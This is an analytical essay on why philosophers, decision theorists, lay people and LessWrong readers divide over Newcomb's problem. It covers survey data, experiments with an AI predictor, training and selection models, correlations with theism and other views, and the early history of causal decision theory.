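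The test may underestimate people's ability to separate the two preferences, though. It came straight after the choice, and someone who has just decided that taking the money is right may think the second question is about whether she stands by her decision. Six of the 15 two-boxers in the first experiment separated the two preferences, compared with five of 61 in the second. Perhaps the few people who took the money when the presentation favoured refusing it had thought harder about why, but with only 15 of them, this is only a possibility.

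### Real money and a predictor with no record

Unlike the experiments with a perfect record, the newest ones didn't tell participants how accurate the predictor was. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports four studies with 1,305 online participants, with plans registered in advance. In two of the studies, participants chose for real money. Box A held $1, and Box B held $3 or nothing, depending on what an AI system had supposedly predicted. In fact, the system made no predictions. For comparison, other participants faced the same boxes but were told that a random device had determined the contents of Box B.

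In the first study, 41% took one box with the AI predictor and 26% with the random device. In the second, 42% to 45% took one box with the AI, depending on whether they had chatted with it beforehand, and 15% with the random device. Both CDT and EDT recommend taking two boxes when the contents are random, so participants who took one box with the random device gave up a dollar, even though they had all passed a comprehension check. Some of the one-boxers in any poll may likewise have reasons unrelated to prediction, or may be confused.

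These results don't show that most of the public rejects EDT. If the predictor's accuracy is *p*, one-boxing is worth $3 × *p* and two-boxing is worth $4 − $3 × *p*, so EDT recommends one box only if *p* is above two-thirds. When Naito and Shirado asked participants in the second study how often the AI would match their choice, the average answer was about 62%. At that accuracy, one-boxing is worth $1.86 and two-boxing $2.14, so EDT and CDT both recommend taking both boxes. Individual estimates varied, but one-boxers and two-boxers did not differ significantly in how accurate they thought the AI was, so a calculation like EDT's probably doesn't fully explain who took one box.

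A third study used everyday versions of the problem. In one story, a company has interviewed you and already decided whether to offer you a job. It made the offer only if it predicted that you would not interview elsewhere, and you must now decide whether to accept an interview with another firm. Across this story and two others, about a phone plan and freelance work, people chose the equivalent of taking one box in 27% of cases when an AI made the prediction, 37% when human experts did, and 11% when there was no prediction.

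In the last study, participants played five rounds and saw the result of each. For half of them, the AI always predicted two-boxing, so Box B was empty and anyone who took only that box earned nothing. One-boxing declined over the rounds, but 31% still took one box in the fifth. Repeating the game changes the problem, because a player might hope to influence later predictions by building a reputation.

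### A small doubt about causation

The size of the prize matters for another reason, even to people who reason causally. Dilip Ninan, a philosopher whose argument Greene and colleagues discuss, suggested in 2014 that anyone facing Newcomb's problem should assign at least a small probability to the choice affecting the boxes. If the prize is large enough, CDT may then recommend taking one box.

Let *c* be the probability that your choice determines the contents of the opaque box. Compared with two-boxing, one-boxing gains you $999,000 if your choice determines the contents and costs you $1,000 if not. On CDT, one-boxing is therefore better when $999,000 × *c* is greater than $1,000 × (1 − *c*), that is, when *c* is above 0.1%. In general, the threshold is the guaranteed amount divided by the prize.

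| Version | Guaranteed amount and prize | Stated accuracy | Threshold for *c* | Took one box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greene and colleagues, first experiment | $1,000 and $1,000,000 | No errors in 2 million | 0.1% | 85% |
| Greene and colleagues, second experiment | $1,000 and $1,000,000 | No errors in 2 million | 0.1% | 34% |
| *Thinking through uncertainty* | 20 and 250 points | 92% for one-boxers, 83% for two-boxers | 8% | 65% |
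| Naito and Shirado, AI predictor | $1 and $3 | None given | 33% | 41% to 45% |

In the standard version, someone who is 99.8% sure that her choice cannot affect the money should take one box, according to CDT. Telling people that backward causation is impossible may not remove such a small doubt, especially when the predictor's record seems to have no ordinary explanation. Someone who picks one box in a poll may therefore be following evidential decision theory by instinct, or may be reasoning causally without fully believing that her choice cannot affect the money.

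### The starting point and the gap between groups

The size of any training effect depends on which lay result we use as the baseline. In the 2020 survey of philosophers, 77% of the specialists who chose a side took two boxes. In Greene and colleagues' first experiment, 15% of lay people did so, a difference of 62 points, which would leave a lot for training or selection to explain. In their second experiment, 66% did so. That difference is 11 points, with a margin of error of about 16, so there may be no real difference between specialists and lay people.

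Part of the gap between groups could also come from differences in how their members learned about the problem. Nozick's report in Gardner's column contains two tables of the same four payoffs. One has a column for when the predictor is right and another for when it is wrong. The first column lists $1,000 for taking both boxes and $1,000,000 for taking one. The other table sorts the payoffs by whether the million is in the box, which makes the dominance argument easier to see. If philosophy students usually learn the problem from the second table, while other people hear mainly about the predictor's record, the groups could start with different intuitions before anyone defers to a teacher or a majority. LessWrong readers' intuitions could also reflect how they learned about the problem, if they usually did so through stories about a predictor that never fails.

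The responses of Gardner's readers are evidence against giving this explanation too much weight. They had seen the dominance argument alongside its rival and still favoured one box by more than two to one. Specialists also know both tables well, so a difference in presentation could explain their view only if first impressions last through years of study. None of these polls and experiments followed people long enough to test whether they do.

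## Does training change minds, or do two-boxers go into decision theory?

Nobody has followed a group of people from their first encounter with Newcomb's problem to a career in decision theory. The nearest substitute is to compare people at different stages, as Shulman did with the 2009 survey of philosophers in *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* The further along people were, the more of them took two boxes. The percentages below are shares of those who chose a side:

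| Group in 2009 | Chose a side | One box | Two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy undergraduates | 75 of 217 | 40 (53%) | 35 (47%) |
| Philosophy faculty | 490 of 931 | 198 (40%) | 292 (60%) |
| Specialists in decision theory | 27 of 31 | 8 (30%) | 19 (70%) |

Shulman mentioned both training and selection in passing as possible causes.

### Two models of the same figures

Suppose that training is the only cause. Students' views on Newcomb's problem don't affect whether they become specialists, but some one-boxers change their minds during training and no two-boxers do. One-boxers must then fall from 53.3% to 29.6% of those with an opinion, so about 44% of the initial one-boxers must switch (1 − 29.6/53.3).

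If nobody ever changes their mind, two-boxers must be about 2.7 times as likely as one-boxers to become specialists. The ratio of two-boxers to one-boxers is 35 to 40 (0.875) among undergraduates and 19 to 8 (2.375) among specialists, and 2.375/0.875 is about 2.7. For example, if 1% of one-boxers and 2.7% of two-boxers became specialists, 10,000 students with an opinion would produce about 53 one-boxing specialists and 127 two-boxing ones. Two-boxers would then make up 70% of the field, as in the training model.

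Many mixtures of the two fit equally well. If two-boxers are *s* times as likely as one-boxers to enter the field, and a share *c* of the one-boxers who enter it then convert, the figures require only that

*c* = 0.704 − 0.259 × *s*.

If two-boxers are twice as likely as one-boxers to enter decision theory, 19% of the one-boxers who enter must convert to two-boxing. Selection and training could also work against each other. If two-boxers were only half as likely to enter, 57% of the one-boxers who entered would have to convert. Some people may also switch from two-boxing to one-boxing. If both groups were equally likely to enter and 10% of two-boxers became one-boxers, 53% of one-boxers would have to become two-boxers to produce the same result.

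A survey taken at one moment cannot distinguish these possibilities. It gives the number of one-boxers in each group, but the models differ only in how many of the specialists used to be one-boxers and how many one-boxers never specialized. The larger 2020 survey has the same limitation. In it, 23% of the specialists who chose a side took one box, compared with 46% of other philosophers. Either half of all one-boxers convert when they take up decision theory, or two-boxers are nearly three times as likely as one-boxers to take it up, or both effects occur to a lesser degree.

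### Students with no opinion

Both models leave out most of the undergraduates. Of the 217 who took the survey, 142 (65%) did not choose a side, and 114 of those said they were not familiar enough with the problem. Only four of the 31 specialists (13%) did not choose a side. So we also have to explain how people who had no view came to have one.

The whole gradient could come from undecided people forming a view later, even if everyone who already has an opinion keeps it and opinions have no effect on who becomes a specialist. Of every 100 undergraduates, about 18 were one-boxers and 16 were two-boxers. Of every 100 specialists, about 26 were one-boxers and 61 were two-boxers. On these assumptions, about 53 of every 100 specialists would have formed their view after their undergraduate years, and 86% of those would have chosen two boxes. The same calculation for the faculty as a whole gives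 84%.

Those percentages are higher than the largest share of two-boxers that experimenters have found among untrained people facing a reliable predictor, which was 66% in Greene and colleagues' second experiment. If this model is right, something other than an ordinary first reaction leads latecomers to take two boxes. It could be what they read, who taught them, or the kind of person who studies decision theory. Teaching would not have to change anyone's mind, because a student who has never heard of Newcomb's problem may form a first opinion from the lecture that introduces it.

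### Comparing different people

All these calculations treat the undergraduates as younger versions of the specialists, which they were not. The 2009 PhilPapers survey had 3,226 respondents, including 829 graduate students but only 217 undergraduates, even though undergraduates greatly outnumber graduate students in philosophy departments. The undergraduates who volunteered were therefore probably unusually keen. Keen undergraduates are also more likely to go on to graduate school, so some of the selection may already have happened. Shulman's comparison leaves out the graduate students, whose answers could help show whether opinion shifts before or after people begin a doctorate.

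The groups also belong to different generations. A specialist who was 50 in 2009 would have been an undergraduate around 1980. If most students at that time were two-boxers, the gradient could have appeared without any training or selection. The little evidence available is against this explanation. Among the readers who wrote to Gardner in the 1970s and picked a side, 71% took one box, and year of birth was not a notable predictor of the faculty's answers in 2009.

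The number of specialists was also small, so the 24-point gap between them and undergraduates has a margin of error of about 21 points. In the training model, the share of one-boxers who convert could be anywhere from almost none to about 70%. In the selection model, two-boxers could be from 1.1 to 7 times as likely as one-boxers to enter the field. The 2020 survey makes it much more likely that specialists differ from other philosophers, but it had no comparable sample of undergraduates.

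### The same philosophers eleven years later

The 2020 survey does offer one comparison of people with their earlier selves. Some of the philosophers in the 2009 target group answered again, about 337 of them to judge by the published percentages:

| Philosophers who answered in both years | 2009 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| One box | 23.1% | 21.7% |
| Two boxes | 35.0% | 33.5% |
| Neither | 41.9% | 44.8% |

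Each camp lost about five people. Among those who chose a side, the two-boxers' share was 60.2% in 2009 and 60.7% in 2020, so there was no sign of a drift towards two-boxing. The same philosophers did change their views on some other questions. For example, support for consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its consequences, fell from 29% to 24%.

These are net figures, so they would be the same if 20 one-boxers had become two-boxers while 20 two-boxers became one-boxers. Everyone in the group already had a post at a leading department in 2009, and most were not decision theorists. The result is evidence against gradual conversion in mid-career, but training could still change minds earlier, when people first study decision theory.

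### Why would two-boxers choose decision theory?

The selection explanation also needs a mechanism. Belief in God might well lead someone into the philosophy of religion, but it is harder to imagine a student choosing a career because of her answer to Newcomb's problem. A one-boxer might be put off by a field where most people think she is making a mistake, or have more trouble finding a supervisor or a job there, but there is no direct evidence that this happens.

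More likely, some other trait both draws people to decision theory and inclines them to take two boxes. Decision theorists differ from other philosophers in ways that a course on decision theory would not obviously produce. In 2020 they were somewhat more likely to favour capitalism over socialism, and to think that a person could survive having her brain replaced by a digital copy, though both correlations were weak (about 0.15). These differences suggest that the field attracts a particular kind of philosopher, but not that such philosophers favour two-boxing before they study the problem.

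Training and selection have been hard to separate in research on philosophy students in general. In a review of the evidence, Prinzing and Vazquez report that philosophers are on average better at logical reasoning, more reflective and more open-minded than other people. They found no good evidence that studying philosophy had caused these differences, some of which seemed to result from selection. They later found signs of both effects in records from more than half a million American undergraduates. Students with stronger verbal abilities were more likely to study philosophy, and philosophy majors still did better than other majors after the analysis adjusted for their starting levels.

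### In the classroom

Nobody appears to have published a poll of students on Newcomb's problem before and after a course in decision theory, which would be the obvious way to look for a training effect.

In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes an undergraduate class he taught that split between the two answers. The one-boxers generally argued that committing to one box would make it likely that the predictor put the million there, and few of them used EDT's reasoning. After some discussion, many agreed that their argument also supports taking one box when both boxes are transparent. EDT recommends taking both in that case, since the contents are already known.

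If Schwarz's students are typical, a course could turn one-boxers into two-boxers without persuading anyone to abandon EDT, since few would have held it. They would only have to learn to separate two questions: which commitment it would be good to have made before the prediction, and which act is best once the boxes are filled. Some would still say that the best commitment determines the best act. But the evidence is one teacher's impression of his classes, and he does not say how many students changed their minds.

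The best study of philosophy students over time used thought experiments other than Newcomb's problem. Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers, describes it in *Does Studying Philosophy Develop Special Skills That Improve One's Intuitions?* Bartosz Maćkiewicz, Katarzyna Kuś and Witold Hensel gave ten famous cases to 226 undergraduates at the University of Warsaw up to seven times over three and a half years. Some were studying philosophy, and the rest were cognitive science students who served as a comparison group to allow for the effects of age and of university education in general.

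The philosophy students changed their answers most on two cases about knowledge. In the Gettier case, someone has good reasons for a belief that turns out to be true only by luck. In the other, a driver looks at a real barn in an area full of convincing fakes. According to most textbooks, neither person has knowledge, and lecturers at Warsaw discussed both cases in the first semester. Maćkiewicz and colleagues scored each response from −5 to +5, combining the student's answer with their confidence in it. By the second semester, the philosophy students had moved 2.3 points further towards the textbook answer than the comparison group on the Gettier case, and 1.9 points further on the barn case. They changed much less on a third case about knowledge, which the lecturers did not cover. Their answers to one of the ethics cases shifted after the ethics course began, but the shift had disappeared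 a semester later.

Maćkiewicz and colleagues also looked for selection. The philosophy students already differed from the comparison group on the barn case when they arrived, so people with certain intuitions may be more likely to choose philosophy. But the first answers of students who left the study by the third round did not differ significantly from those of students who stayed. If students with unorthodox intuitions tend to give up philosophy, the effect was too small to detect in this group. The result leaves open whether such students later avoid particular specialisms.

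### Learning an argument or learning what people say

If training does turn people into two-boxers, it may be because they come to understand the dominance argument, or because they pick up the opinion of the people around them. A survey before and after a course would not show which, because students would end up agreeing with their teachers either way.

Maćkiewicz and colleagues favour the second kind of explanation for their own results. If students had acquired a general skill at judging cases, it should have carried over to cases they had not been taught. It did not, so the researchers suggest that students learn the standard verdicts and may "simply adopt the corresponding beliefs without much deliberation". This inference is too quick, because an argument about a particular case would also be expected to change opinions about that case and not others. A student who comes to see why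 a lucky guess is not knowledge has learned something, even if it does not help her with the next puzzle. One commenter on the Daily Nous article similarly objected that philosophers' expertise should lie in formulating arguments, and that giving yes-or-no answers to thought experiments is a small part of what they do.

Other studies have tested whether expertise protects philosophers from irrelevant influences. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) gave philosophers and other academics versions of the trolley problem, which asks whether to sacrifice one person to save five, and a choice between medical programmes described in terms of either lives saved or lives lost. The order of the cases and the wording affected the philosophers' judgements at least as much as those of the other academics. Making people wait and think about different ways of describing the case did not reduce these effects,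 nor did familiarity with the problems, a stable prior opinion, or expertise on the issues in question.

Later results are more mixed. The 2020 survey of philosophers reproduced the trolley effect. In one question order, 89% would divert the trolley onto one person, compared with 78% in the other. But Bourget and Chalmers tested nine other pairs of related questions and found no clear order effect in any of them. Horvath and Wiegmann found in 2022 that the wording of the medical choice still influenced philosophers, but that ethicists resisted a different bias that affected lay people. In the same year, Schindler and Saint-Germier found that people with doctorates in philosophy were slightly better than lay people at identifying which details of a thought experiment matter.

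Of these studies, only the 2020 survey included Newcomb's problem. Bourget and Chalmers looked for order effects between every pair of its questions and found only two clear ones, neither involving Newcomb's problem. Results about other cases may not carry over, because a specialist's view of Newcomb's problem rests on years of argument, which should make it more stable than a quick reaction to a story. But Schwitzgebel and Cushman's results count against assuming that specialists must have better judgement simply because they are specialists. It would be useful to know whether specialists' answers depend on how the problem is presented, as lay people's seem to.

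Teaching can improve reasoning in some circumstances. *Critical Thinking Classes Can Debias Reasoning* (Bishop et al., 2026) describes a semester of training in rules for avoiding common errors. Students first saw each rule in cases where they were inclined to apply it, and committed to its being correct. They then practised it in cases where they were less likely to apply it properly. They showed smaller biases than students in philosophy classes without this training for every rule except the one about the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of one result makes the opposite result more likely. The improvements exceeded 0.8 standard deviations, which psychologists consider large, and lasted up to 16 months.

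A teacher could introduce two-boxing in much the same way, starting with easy decisions where one option is plainly better whatever happens and then applying the same rule to Newcomb's problem. This is good teaching if the rule holds there, but otherwise it would train students to make a mistake with great confidence. One-boxers can point out that dominance reasoning fails in some cases. For example, a student who reasons that she will either pass or fail, and would rather not have revised in either case, has ignored the effect of revising on whether she passes. Causal theorists reply that Newcomb's problem is different because the choice has no effect on what is in the boxes, but one-boxers deny that this is the relevant difference. Bishop and colleagues could measure improvement because the correct answers to their problems, unlike the answer to Newcomb's, were not in dispute.

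Students might also learn to take the story as stated, which is less contentious. Greene and colleagues suggest in *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* that many lay one-boxers tacitly assume a causal link between the choice and the money. If so, a student who stopped assuming this could switch to two boxes while reasoning causally throughout. The student would then understand the problem better, as a one-boxer could agree, but the switch would not show that CDT is correct. Such switches would remove people who had misunderstood the problem from the one-boxing side and leave those who take one box for better reasons.

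### Can deference keep a majority going?

A further difficulty with explaining the specialists' two-boxing majority by deference to teachers is that new specialists who keep their own opinions would dilute the majority in each generation. Suppose that 65% of new specialists begin with no opinion and each adopts the view of one teacher, chosen without regard to that view. The other 35% keep the opinions they had as undergraduates, and 47% of them favour two boxes. If 70% of the teachers are two-boxers, the share in the next generation will be 0.65 × 70% + 0.35 × 47%, or about 62%. It will be 57% in the generation after that, then 53%, and will keep falling towards 47%.

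If the undecided students follow the majority of the field instead of an individual teacher, all of them take two boxes, and the share of two-boxers is 0.65 × 100% + 0.35 × 47%, or about 81%, in every generation. This is close to the 77% found among specialists in 2020, but the assumptions are much too simple for the match to mean anything. A persuasive argument or a steady inflow of two-boxers could also maintain the majority. But students who follow the majority would preserve a one-boxing majority just as well, so which answer prevails would depend on which one had the majority at the start.

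## Do personality and other beliefs predict the answer?

People's answers may also come from a temperament or general view of the world that they had before they met any decision theorists. Such traits offer an alternative to explanations based on a person's group, but they could also be why the person joined it. The selection explanation requires a trait that both draws people to decision theory and inclines them to take two boxes.

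### Belief in God

In the 2009 survey of philosophers, most theists with an opinion took one box, and most atheists with an opinion took two. Shulman's *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* reports a correlation of 0.125, from 655 pairs of answers. If there were no link, a correlation that large would turn up about once in a thousand samples.

The link is probably real, then, but it is weak. A correlation of 0.125 means that one answer accounts for about 1.6% of the variation in the other (0.125² ≈ 0.016). If we treat both questions as choices between two options, a correlation of this size means that about 54% of theists and 38% of atheists take one box. Only about one in six of the philosophers who took a side on God were theists, so this 16-point gap does little to help predict answers. Guessing "one box" for every theist and "two boxes" for every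 atheist would be right about 61% of the time, compared with about 60% for guessing "two boxes" for everyone.

Religious belief doesn't explain the differences between groups any better. Specialists in decision theory are more atheistic than other philosophers, but even if all of them were atheists, we would expect only about 62% of those who chose a side to take two boxes. The actual figure in 2009 was 70%. Shulman observes that atheism and physicalism, the view that the mind is wholly physical, are both generally popular on LessWrong. Both views are associated with two-boxing, so we would expect LessWrong readers to lean towards two boxes, but they favour one by about nine to one.

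### Other philosophical views

Several other answers in the 2009 survey had links with one-boxing of about the same strength. These come from PhilPapers' *Highest linear correlations*, which lists correlations of 0.1 or more:

| One-boxing goes with | Meaning | Correlation | Variation accounted for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying with Wittgenstein | | 0.150 | 2.3% |
| The A-theory of time | The present is objectively special | 0.141 | 2.0% |
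| Non-physicalism | The mind is not wholly physical | 0.139 | 1.9% |
| Non-classical logic | The standard laws of logic need revising | 0.136 | 1.8% |
| Communitarianism | Politics should give weight to shared community values | 0.128 | 1.6% |
| Theism | God exists | 0.125 | 1.6% |
| Scientific anti-realism | Successful theories need not describe reality | 0.121 | 1.5% |
| Not identifying with David Lewis | | 0.119 | 1.4% |
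| Internalism about moral motivation | Judging an act right brings some motivation to do it | 0.102 | 1.0% |

Bourget and Chalmers warn that a survey with about 2,000 pairs of answers to compare will produce some correlations by chance. But Newcomb's problem can be paired with only 48 other answers, and six of those correlations are above 0.12. With about 650 respondents to each pair, chance should produce a correlation that large for roughly one answer in 500, so at least some of the six must be real. Bourget and Chalmers add, however, that correlations between 0.1 and 0.2 are often considered too weak to support conclusions about what causes them.

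The links also overlap, because theists are much likelier than atheists to reject physicalism (a correlation of 0.393). We can estimate how strong the link between theism and one-boxing would be among philosophers with the same view of the mind:

(0.125 − 0.393 × 0.139) / √((1 − 0.393²) × (1 − 0.139²)) ≈ 0.08.

About a third of the correlation between theism and answers to Newcomb's problem disappears after controlling for physicalism. Theism, non-physicalism and the A-theory of time together account for less than 4% of the variation in answers. These estimates are rough because the published correlations used to calculate them each come from a slightly different set of respondents.

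The link with the A-theory is the opposite of what one might expect, because someone who thinks that the past differs in kind from the future should, if anything, give more weight to the fact that the prediction has already been made. Views about time may not matter much here. Greene and colleagues found little or no connection among lay people between answers to Newcomb's problem and a preference for having good experiences in the future and bad ones in the past.

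Lewis was a prominent causal decision theorist, so his admirers may have learned two-boxing from him, or they may admire him because they agree with him. Wittgenstein died in 1951, nine years before Newcomb devised the problem, so his admirers cannot have learned an answer from his work. Their link to the answer, the strongest in the table, must come from something more general, such as a way of doing philosophy or the kind of person it attracts.

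### Groups with as many one-boxers as two-boxers

In 2020, about 44% of the philosophers who chose a side took one box. Among the groups that the survey's list of strongest correlations picks out by their answers to other questions, one-boxers at least equalled two-boxers in 17:

| Answer to another question in 2020 | One box | Two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Eating meat and other animal products is permissible | 168 | 168 |
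| Virtue ethics | 112 | 100 |
| Philosophy aims at wisdom | 96 | 88 |
| Communitarianism | 84 | 67 |
| Philosophy aims at goodness or justice | 73 | 69 |
| Hume was a sceptic | 72 | 63 |
| There is no a priori knowledge (knowledge independent of experience) | 62 | 58 |
| Pragmatic reply to scepticism about the external world | 51 | 37 |
| Knowledge is justified true belief | 49 | 34 |
| The meaning of most or all words depends on context | 49 | 34 |
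| Identifies with W. V. Quine | 33 | 22 |
| Truth depends on what can be known | 26 | 26 |
| The moral argument for God is the strongest | 22 | 12 |
| Scepticism about the external world | 20 | 18 |
| Panpsychism (consciousness is everywhere in nature) | 16 | 13 |
| There is no philosophical knowledge | 12 | 5 |
| Identifies with Marx | 8 | 2 |

None of these groups on its own has a clear one-boxing majority. Among communitarians, 56% chose one box, with a margin of error of 8 points, and even the 8-to-2 split among Marx's admirers could easily arise by chance in an evenly divided group. The survey asked dozens of other questions, so some groups would reach an even split by luck. Communitarianism deserves more attention than the rest because it was also associated with one-boxing in 2009. Theists as a whole are not on the list.

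Of the virtue ethicists who chose a side, 53% took one box, and it is easy to think of reasons why. They judge acts by the character they express, so they may like the thought that it pays to be the kind of person who takes one box, or think it greedy to take both. But with a majority that small, either few of them are persuaded by such reasoning or other considerations weigh against it. It also would not explain why Quine's admirers lean the same way.

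### Two-boxing and classical logic

Bourget and Chalmers also applied principal component analysis, which finds combinations of answers that tend to vary together, to the 2009 answers and extracted seven components. The first, which they call anti-naturalism, combines theism, non-physicalism and belief in a free will that is incompatible with determinism. Two-boxing correlated most strongly with the seventh, at 0.58. Classical logic and invariantism, the view that the standards for "knowing" something do not change with the context, each correlated with that component at 0.48. The analysis grouped relativists and contextualists together as opponents of invariantism, but only 3% of respondents were relativists and 40% were contextualists, so the component has more to do with rejecting contextualism than relativism.

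Bourget and Chalmers say it is unclear what the component captures, and it changed when they used other methods of analysis, whereas the first five components hardly did. One could interpret it as a temperament that favors rules without exceptions, which might lead a person to find the dominance argument compelling and distrust any reason to set it aside. The figure of 0.58 makes the pattern look stronger than it is, because answers to Newcomb's problem help define the component. The direct correlation between two-boxing and classical logic is only 0.136.

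### Why might theists take one box?

Perhaps theists find the predictor easier to take seriously because they already believe in a God who knows what they will do. *The Puritans would one-box*, a blog post, gives a historical example. Many Puritans believed that, before creating the world, God had chosen whom to save, and that nothing they did could change his choice. They still worked hard and looked for success, partly because success would be evidence that God had chosen them. This resembles the evidential argument for taking one box, which treats that choice as evidence that the box contains the million.

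The blogger admits several weaknesses in the comparison. The Puritans seem to have thought that a lazy life would be more enjoyable in the short term, but the blogger is unsure that they were right. If they were wrong, they gave up nothing by working hard and had no equivalent of the extra $1,000. Most Puritans followed their ministers instead of reasoning the matter out, and most Christians today reject the doctrine. Theist philosophers tend to believe in a free will that rules out determinism (a correlation of 0.385), so their views differ from the Puritans'. The 2009 survey had no question about divine foreknowledge, so its data cannot show whether believers in it are the ones who take one box.

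A second possibility is that theists have absorbed less of the analytic tradition, and with it less of the case for two-boxing. There is some evidence that they have absorbed less of the tradition, since atheism had a correlation of 0.163 with identifying as analytic. But identifying as analytic had a correlation of less than 0.1 with two-boxing. Multiplying the two correlations shows that this explanation could account for a correlation of at most 0.016 between theism and one-boxing, about an eighth of the actual 0.125. The label "analytic" is a crude measure of what someone has studied, so the true contribution could be larger, but it would have to be many times larger to explain the link.

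Some replies to Shulman's post instead attribute the difference to atheists' motives. The reply that linked two-boxing to pride in being rational adds that atheists have more of this pride than theists. Another suggests that atheists take both boxes to deny that the predictor has godlike powers. No study has measured either motive. LessWrong readers are a counterexample, since they also prize rationality and mostly reject religion but tend to one-box. The second reply exempts them on the grounds that they are used to thinking about very capable AI and don't confuse it with a god. That may be true, but the exemption is needed only because the explanation fails for them.

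Religious belief influences some philosophical judgements. De Cruz's *Religious beliefs and philosophical views* (2018) cites evidence that theist philosophers of religion respond more favourably than others to arguments for God's existence. But theists already believe the conclusion of those arguments, and they have nothing obvious to gain from a case for one-boxing.

### Personality and reasoning style

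William James proposed in 1907 that temperament influences philosophers more than their stated premises do. In *The psychology of philosophy*, Yaden and Anderson tested this idea on 314 professional philosophers, 264 of them professors. They asked the 30 questions from the 2009 survey and measured personality, interest in numbers, well-being, mental health, drug use and religious experience, among other things. On Newcomb's problem, 29.9% took two boxes, 27.1% took one and 43.0% did neither. Two-boxers made up 52% of those who chose a side, compared with 60% in 2009, a difference within the margin of error.

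After correcting for the number of comparisons, Yaden and Anderson found no significant link between any of the traits and answers to Newcomb's problem, or between any personality trait and any philosophical view. They compared each trait with 70 views, so three or four would pass the usual test of significance by luck. To prevent this, they multiplied each *p*-value by 70. With 314 people, only correlations of about 0.19 or more could then pass, and the link between theism and one-boxing would have failed at its 2009 strength. They also measured each of the five personality traits with just two questions, which would make any real link look weaker. The study is good evidence against a strong effect of personality on answers to Newcomb's problem, but it could easily have missed a weak one.

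Interest in numbers had no link with two-boxing strong enough to survive the correction, although it had looked like a promising candidate for the trait that a selection explanation requires. It might lead someone into a mathematical field, and in this sample it was associated with physicalism and consequentialism, both of which were slightly more common among decision theorists in 2009.

The trait might instead be a habit of reflection. In *Great Minds Do Not Think Alike*, Byrd (2022) reported two studies of how reflection relates to philosophical views, with 1,299 philosophers and lay people in total. He measured reflection with questions that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best known, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs five. In the second study, he added newer and less mathematical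 questions because many philosophers know the old ones. He also measured personality, numeracy, logical skill and open-mindedness, and recorded whether each person had or was working towards a philosophy doctorate.

Byrd's 19 survey questions did not include Newcomb's problem, but his method is relevant because he checked whether links between traits and philosophical views remained when he held other traits constant. More reflective people were more likely to be physicalists, for example, with a correlation of 0.29, but he could no longer detect this link after the adjustment. Most of the links between reflection and philosophical views disappeared in the same way. Theism was one of the exceptions. Even after the adjustment, people who fell for the tempting wrong answers were more likely to believe in God, whereas having a philosophy doctorate made no clear difference.

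This suggests another explanation of the theism link, that less reflective people are drawn both to theism and to one-boxing, but it is unlikely to explain the whole link. In Byrd's second study, the correlation between giving the tempting answers and theism was 0.35 before any adjustment. If this alone explained the correlation of 0.125 between theism and one-boxing, giving the tempting answers would have to correlate with one-boxing at about 0.36 (0.125/0.35). Yaden and Anderson gave their philosophers the bat-and-ball question and two others like it, and a correlation that strong would very probably have survived their correction.

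## How did causal decision theory become the majority view in philosophy?

Personality and wider beliefs explain little of the division over Newcomb's problem. A majority can also form because a few influential people settle on an answer early and teach it to others. Nozick reported an even split among his friends and students in 1969, and in 2009 about 70% of the specialists who chose a side took two boxes. Nobody seems to have polled the profession in between, so we don't know when two-boxers became a majority of specialists, or whether they always were. The remaining evidence for testing this explanation is what people wrote, whom they thanked, where they worked and, in a few cases, why they changed their minds.

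### How the problem reached philosophers

Newcomb never published his problem or a defence of his preference for one box. According to Wolpert and Benford, he had long conversations about the problem with Nozick, Gardner, the physicist Martin Kruskal and others. But most philosophers learned of it from Nozick.

Nozick (1969), in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, leaned towards taking both boxes. He made many of the points that causal theorists later accepted, though he still used only one kind of expected utility. Brian Skyrms, who later helped develop CDT, described the period in his *Preface to this edition* (2016), written for a reissue of a book by Eells. He recalled that most philosophers at the time knew Jeffrey's decision theory, and that Nozick presented the problem as a conflict between that theory and dominance.

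Philosophers met Newcomb's problem as a possible counterexample to the theory they knew, in an article by Robert Nozick, who was inclined to think it was one. The way the problem is presented seems to strongly affect lay people's answers, so Nozick's presentation may have given two-boxing an early advantage. Any advantage was probably small, because the people who heard the problem from Nozick himself divided almost evenly.

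### Two-boxers needed a new theory

The earliest known statement of causal expected utility is in Stalnaker's *Letter to David Lewis* (1980), written on 21 May 1972. Stalnaker had just discovered Nozick's puzzle, and his intuitive reaction was that the dominating choice was the only rational one. This seemed to conflict with maximizing expected utility, so he proposed calculating expected utility from the probabilities of conditionals, which became one of the standard formulations of CDT. He wrote that only "an ostrich" would count mere evidence of a good outcome as a reason to act.

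Stalnaker thought it was rational to take both boxes before he developed his theory. He had read Nozick, so he already knew some of the arguments, but he cannot have been deferring to a community of causal decision theorists because none existed yet. Conformity may explain why later philosophers favored taking both boxes, but not why the first causal decision theorists did.

A shared research interest in conditionals is a more plausible explanation. Stalnaker published a theory of conditionals in 1968, and Lewis published a book in 1973 on counterfactuals, which are conditionals about what would have happened. In *An Intellectual Biography of the Young David Lewis*, Janssen-Lauret and MacBride trace Lewis's acquaintance with the counterfactual analysis of causation to his undergraduate years, before Newcomb's problem was published. This interest could have influenced these philosophers in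 two ways, and the record fits both. They may have recognized that the problem called for counterfactuals because they understood them unusually well. They may also have welcomed a theory of choice that gave them another use for counterfactuals.

Allan Gibbard and William Harper turned Stalnaker's suggestion into a full theory. They presented a short version at a congress in London, Ontario, in August 1975. A longer version, *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Gibbard and Harper 1976), circulated as a discussion paper from Northwestern University and appeared in a book in 1978. Critics writing in a journal that year disputed their use of counterfactuals. Lewis was already extending the theory in an unpublished 1977 manuscript, "Gibbard-Harper Decision Theory with Chancy Outcomes", which is listed in a Philosophie.ch bibliography.

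Two-boxers had more reason to write than one-boxers. Jeffrey's theory already supported taking one box, so a philosopher who accepted it but took both had to replace the theory, repair it or explain the conflict away. Even if the profession had been evenly divided in the 1970s, two-boxers might have published more, and a student reading about the problem in 1980 could have mistaken a majority in print for a majority of philosophers. A majority can grow in this way without a better argument or a powerful teacher. Whether this happened is a conjecture, since there seems to be no count of the articles on each side.

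### One theory with several inventors

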